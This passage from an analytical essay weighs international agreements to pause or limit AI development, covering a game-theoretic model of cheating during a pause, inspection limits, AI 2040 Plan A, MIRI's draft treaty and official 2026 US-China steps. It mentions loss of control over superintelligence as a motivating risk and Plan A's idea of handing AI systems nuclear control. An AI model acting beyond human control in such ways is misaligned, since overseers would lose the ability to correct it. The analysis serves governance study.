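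The honest side must also be willing to restart. It is willing under the payoffs above, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But in the scenario that Gan uses for the physical side of the model, a race at full speed has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather tolerate the follower's cheating than race at that risk, and the follower would know it. About six months of safety research would make a race safe enough for the threat to restart to be believable, and the agreement could then work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. So a shared fear of catastrophe, which should help rivals sign an agreement, can make it harder to enforce.

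The benefit of a pause depends heavily on whether the first side to finish can then end the danger from the other's project. If it can, a 24-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. If both sides instead go on to finish their own systems, the pause cuts the chance only from 99 to 79 percent.

Two of Gan's assumptions probably make the window look as if it shrinks faster than it would. One is that a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of capability first. The other is that both sides keep adding chips. An agreement that froze the number of chips would remove the main reason the window shrinks, although better algorithms could still speed up a secret project.

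### Inspections that reveal too much

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the security risk of being inspected. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to endanger the state they are inspecting. If they see less, that state is safer, but its rival can't be sure it is complying. The two sides can agree only if some level of access reassures the rival without putting the inspected state in too much danger.

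An inspector who reads a developer's training code can check that a training run is allowed, but also learns how the developer trains its models. A list of data centres lets inspectors count chips, but a rival could also use it to target missiles. The leader has more algorithmic secrets to lose, so it will probably resist code inspections more strongly.

Gan's example leaves little room for such losses. At the start of the pause, the necessary monitoring uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each side gains from cooperating. A government that valued its leaked secrets at more than the remaining 0.64 would refuse to sign. By month 18, only 0.04 remains. Leaks could also speed up the follower's research, which would leave less time to respond.

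Sealed devices such as flexHEG would ease this problem, but they don't exist yet. Until they do, inspectors could mainly check things that reveal few secrets, such as the number of chips and their power use.

### What inspectors could check in 2026

Large data centres are easy to spot, and governments could count new chips as they leave the factory. Chips already in use are harder to count. Each side would have to declare its own, and inspectors would need to compare the declarations with old sales records, which smugglers have had strong reasons to falsify.

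It is harder to check what the chips are doing. Inspectors at a declared site could compare its power use and computing records with what the owner says it is training. The tools described in Ansari's April review could help, but nobody has shown that they would work against a hostile state.

Hidden copies of model weights and secret progress on algorithms are nearly impossible to rule out, and a small undeclared data centre could escape notice for a long time. Negotiators would therefore do better to limit large training runs and the number of chips than to ban particular ideas or demand that a developer delete a model.

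Inspectors also do not need to find everything at once. A 1989 American assessment of nuclear verification, which Gan cites, separated collecting information from judging whether a violation mattered and having time to counter it. A hidden site with 1 percent of a country's chips might be a clear violation without giving its owner a dangerous lead.

### A schedule in four steps

In this invented example, developers A and B are both states, and A is ahead. B would need 9 months of secret work to overtake a paused A, and A would need 8 months to gain a decisive lead over a paused B. At first, inspectors would take 9 months to find a secret project, and the honest side would need another month to restart its own. If both stopped at once for 18 months, either could cheat successfully, because the other would take 10 months to respond.

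A short pause is safer even with poor inspectors, because the honest side starts again when the pause ends. In Gan's model, too, the honest side stands still only until it responds to the cheating or the pause ends, and it keeps its position if either happens before the cheat can succeed.

| Months | What both sides do | What they receive beforehand | A's exposure | B's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
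| 1–3 | Declare chips and data centres, and admit inspectors | Limits that will apply if later talks fail | B learns where its sites are | A learns where its sites are |
| 4–6 | Stop adding chips | B gets A's methods for preventing accidents | Up to 3 months without new chips | Up to 3 months without new chips |
| 7–12 | Stop large training runs | B gets the use of A's current models | Stands still for up to 6 months, while B needs 9 | Stands still for up to 6 months, while A needs 8 |
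| 13–30 | Extend the pause | B gets a payment, and A gets inspections at short notice | Stands still for up to 6 months, while B needs 9 | Stands still for up to 6 months, while A needs 8 |

Neither side ever gives up its existing chips, staff or weights, so both can return to racing from any step. The last step is safe only if the inspectors have become fast enough to find a secret project in 5 months. If they still needed 8 months, the honest side would respond after 9 months, which is too late for either side. In that case, the two sides should repeat the six-month pause instead of agreeing to a longer one.

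The chip freeze matters just as much. If both sides kept adding chips and B's catch-up time shrank at the rate in Gan's example, it would fall from 9 months to just over 4 after two years, and A's six-month response would be too slow. For the same reason, A should be careful about compensating B with chips. A delivery that cut B's catch-up time to 7 months would leave A with only one month to spare.

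The table leaves out B's fear that a long pause will keep it in second place. Before month 13, B would probably demand something that A could not take back, such as a copy of A's current model on computers in B's territory. A would have to work out how many months sooner that would let B catch up.

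## How current proposals combine these terms

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes a much longer schedule for the United States and China. The group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A is a recommendation written as a story in which the American government does what the group thinks it should, other countries follow their own interests, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit, report that the group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

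### From a deal in 2029 to a restart in 2040

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with China in 2029. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describe what follows:

1. Both countries declare their chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. All new training stops while they negotiate.
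2. In the early 2030s training resumes. The two countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together, and companies have to publish their research.
3. Around 2035 they pause at AI that matches the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and set them to work on making more capable AI safe.
4. Around 2040, if they are satisfied, they give AI systems control of things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody can use them in a coup. People still make ordinary policy. Work on superintelligence then restarts.

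The third stage can go on indefinitely if the safety problem stays unsolved.

Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* (2026) that companies would publish "everything but the model weights". Inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps Singapore or Switzerland would make sure that each research data centre logs and publishes what it does. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. They would need less monitoring because slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training.

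Kokotajlo and his coauthors don't recommend stopping for ten years or more, because they expect any deal to break down eventually. They also assume that China will cheat. They estimate that inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in an interview that, as a rule of thumb, a tenth of the computing power makes research about three times slower. By that rule, a project with 1.5 percent of the chips would be seven or eight times slower than one with all of them. But it could read everything the open projects published, so it might need less than a decade. This is one reason he and his coauthors want to keep model weights secret. In their scenario, AI at the level of top experts is only two months from superintelligence if nobody slows down.

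### What each side gains and gives up

| | Gains | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Less risk of losing control of AI, or of someone at home using it to seize power | Its lead, its research secrets and its stronger grip on the chip supply |
| China | Time and published research to catch up, and a say over new chips | Secret research, and data centres free of foreign inspectors |
| Leading AI companies | Permission to keep training and selling models | Their secrets and their chance to dominate |
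| Other countries | Access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth | Freedom to build outside the rules, with no real vote on them |

Plan A also caps both powers' economic growth at about one doubling a year and confines the fastest-growing industries to zones that all parties can monitor. If robots and AI let the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, America's would grow about ninefold relative to China's within ten years. China would then lose its security even though it had kept its AI. Few other proposals address the risk that unequal industrial growth could upset a balance in AI.

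### Whether Washington would accept a tie

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that make Plan A attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. Under the plan, China gets American algorithms and time to catch up. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment. Inspections cannot solve this problem, because they only show whether the two sides are keeping terms they have already accepted.

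American companies have given Friedman some support. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping China from evading export controls and copying American models. It thinks this lead would also help in talking to Chinese experts about safety. Plan A asks Anthropic to publish its methods, and predicts that the leading companies will strongly oppose the plan.

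Kokotajlo has not answered Friedman point by point, but two of his other replies bear on the objection. He told a different critic that whoever is falling behind will want a deal more strongly, so the United States will become keener if China catches up. He told Rodriguez that whoever is ahead also has reasons to hold back. He thinks superintelligence could turn on Americans or make a president into a dictator, which the American nuclear arsenal was never likely to do.

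The strength of the second reply depends on how large the American government thinks these dangers are. In a simple version of Fearon's model, suppose that Plan A gives each country half of the prize and that the United States expects an 80 percent chance of winning a race. It should accept Plan A only if it thinks racing would destroy at least 37.5 percent of the prize, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe even under Plan A, which raises the threshold to 47 percent. He considers loss of control more likely than not in a race, so he would accept Plan A, while a president who put the danger at 10 percent would not.

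That president might still accept a different split. Racing would be worth 72 percent of the prize to the United States and, if China agreed about the odds, 18 percent to China, so both would prefer a deal that gave them 75 and 25 percent. Friedman's objection is therefore stronger against a tie than against bargains in general. But if China rated its own chances at 40 percent, no split would satisfy both sides, because together they would want 108 percent of the prize. It may also be impossible to guarantee China a quarter of superintelligence, since a rival with three times as much might take it.

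China may be more confident than Plan A assumes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China already leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and may not believe that a lag of a few months in AI could ruin it. On Kokotajlo's reasoning, this would make Washington more willing to make a deal and Beijing less willing. The best time for a deal would then be while both governments doubt that they are ahead. Forethought's argument for signing early would lead to roughly the same conclusion.

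The deal in Plan A may come after that moment. A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive two years before the story's deal, according to the AI Futures Project's own November forecast. Kokotajlo also regrets that so little happens in the story before the deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. One rule he suggests would make companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research. Congress could pass that rule without first resolving the rivalry between the United States and China.

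### Disputes, and switches that destroy data centres

Plan A includes little detail on how the two countries would make joint decisions. Each would regulate its own companies, with no regulator above them. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this approach to holding a regular Cuban Missile Crisis, and objects that states sign agreements partly to avoid settling every dispute this way.

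Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to propose, that even this loose arrangement would be better than a race, and that they would welcome a better one. A default rule that new training methods must wait until both countries approve them would be a modest improvement. The Chinese regulators in the story would then have to persuade the Americans, and nobody would need to make threats to keep the method out of use.

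Threats matter more here because each side could wreck much of the other's economy. Plan A raises the concern that a deal would leave the world with far more computing power than before, so if the deal collapsed, the race would be even faster. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, a hundred times the computing power makes research ten times faster, so a step to superintelligence that would have taken a year would take about five weeks. Plan A would therefore give the United States and China switches that can destroy each other's new data centres. In case the switches fail, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. The owner would presumably destroy its chips before that happened. Plan A calls this arrangement "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

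It differs from the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe because both states would agree to it beforehand and design the data centres for it. Destroying them should therefore be less likely to start a war than a missile strike. The term would also leave a state worse off if it broke the deal, like the terms that Mattes and Savun found useful after civil wars.

But the switches would not affect both sides equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 100 units of computing power and China 20 when they sign, and that each then adds 900. They would be nearly tied, at 1,000 and 920. If either side then destroyed all the new data centres, the ratio would return to five to one. China would keep the algorithms it had learned, but an American president who regretted the tie could regain much of the old lead, though with terrible economic damage. That option might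 reassure Washington when it signs, but it would worry Beijing.

A country might also use the switches in a quarrel unrelated to AI, especially if its economy depended on AI less than its rival's did. The critic of Plan A's decision-making points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while the signs of a dangerous AI project may amount to a disagreement among experts. Friedman adds that a false alarm could pressure each side to act first. These problems are serious, and of all the parts of Plan A, the switches probably most need the decision rules it lacks.

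Kokotajlo imagines the deal working more like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War than like a treaty, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. This may be one of the plan's better ideas, given how well joint commissions did in Fontana and colleagues' data. But the wartime alliance fell apart soon after the common enemy was defeated, which shows the weakness of relying on one.

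### A halt with little sharing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants governments to stop much earlier. Members of its governance team drafted an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition through a joint Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later.

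The main limits apply to the number of calculations used in training:

| Calculations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

MIRI's *Summary* sets a stricter limit of 10²³ calculations on post-training, the further training of an existing model. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the highest limit allows. Anyone who owns more than 16 advanced chips (16 were worth about half a million dollars in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities, where they could still run existing models.

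The draft also bans research that would make AI in general more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but see no alternative. The number of calculations needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a developer who respected the limit could train a model that would have needed about 240 times as many calculations at the start. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which should be practical because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

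States that broke the rules or refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and then efforts to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country. They think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years.

The draft offers rivals safety from each other and from superintelligence, but little else. Countries that join could get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead. But it would not have to teach China its methods, so in this respect it might find a halt easier to accept than Plan A. China would not face an American superintelligence or have to trust an American promise to share one.

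The choice between the two plans depends heavily on how long a deal can last. MIRI's draft has no end date, and MIRI thinks a halt might need to last for decades. Plan A is sympathetic to a full halt but raises the concern that it would collapse within about ten years, before anyone had used the time well. Friedman reports that the Plan A team gives its own agreement a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being badly weakened in its first decade. If a halt failed at the same rate, it would have only a 14 percent chance of surviving thirty years. It might do better, since it would leave less new computing power to fight over and fewer decisions to quarrel about. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports that Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, doubts Plan A would work as written but thinks trying it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

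William MacAskill has made a less definite proposal for a global convention where countries would negotiate rules for an intelligence explosion. This would give smaller states a chance to speak before the two great powers had settled everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument for early bargains implies that the convention would have to meet before anyone had won the race. Unlike Intelsat's smaller members, most countries at the convention could not count on catching up and improving their terms later.

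### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

Official agreements cover much less than any of these plans. On 29 September 2026, leading American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies get no say over each other's models and share no computing power or profits. If they ever sign a pact with each other, the auditors could make it easier to check.

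After a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control, as Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any written statement from the talks.

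On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. According to Semafor, China's top diplomat said in mid-2026 that China was speeding up its own project, a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

None of these official steps shares power between rivals. The incident channel comes closest to a joint institution, but it only passes on information.

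### The terms side by side

In this table, political terms require joint decisions, military terms require joint control or matched limits on computing power, territorial terms protect each side's own AI, and economic terms share research or wealth. A dash marks an empty cell.

| Proposal or step | Political | Military | Territorial | Economic | Guarantor | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
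| Plan A | Constant talks, with no voting rule | Joint control of new chips, inspected data centres, a shared capability ceiling | Each country keeps its own companies and regulators | Open research, limits on growth, shares for other countries | The two powers, by destroying new data centres; AI systems from about 2040 | Declarations and a pause, gradual progress, a second pause, restart |
| MIRI's draft | Joint Executive Council | Training limits and monitored chips | — | Access to infrastructure for permitted uses | The coalition, through sanctions and disruption | In stages, with no end date |
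| MacAskill's convention | Countries negotiate the rules | — | — | — | — | — |
| White House accord | — | — | — | — | — | Auditors by 31 December, standards by 31 January |
| US-China talks | — | — | — | — | — | Dialogue and incident channel |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | — | — | — | — | — | Talks during 2027 |

Nobody has tried any of the full agreements, so applying the civil war findings to these rows is inference. Plan A has something in every column, but that alone is a poor reason to expect it to last. If it behaved like the broad agreements in Kumek and colleagues' data, the outcome would depend mostly on whether the two sides carried it out, so it would probably either stabilize in its first few years or fail and leave both sides more suspicious than before.

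Plan A may be weakest just before the restart in 2040, when, under Johnson's theory, whichever country expected to come out weaker would defect pre-emptively. Plan A makes this less likely than a deal that froze the American lead would, because it keeps the two countries level. After the restart, both countries would depend on AI enforcers, which would be difficult to verify.

MIRI's draft has no territorial power-sharing terms and almost no economic ones, and most of its detail concerns verification and enforcement. Among Walter's cases it most resembles Lebanon, where the settlement had limited terms and large foreign armies were present. The United States and China could enforce the halt in smaller states, but nobody could enforce it against them, so it would be much more secure against a rogue laboratory in a third country than against a dispute between the two. Adding a promise about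 what each of them would receive when the halt ended might help, because otherwise the side that expected to be weaker by then would have reason to prepare in secret.

The prediction is that the official steps will not stop a race, because each side would still have as much to fear from losing. They could still be a useful start, since the parties can deliver them within weeks and the US-China dialogue could grow into a joint commission if the two governments gave it a permanent staff and decisions to make.
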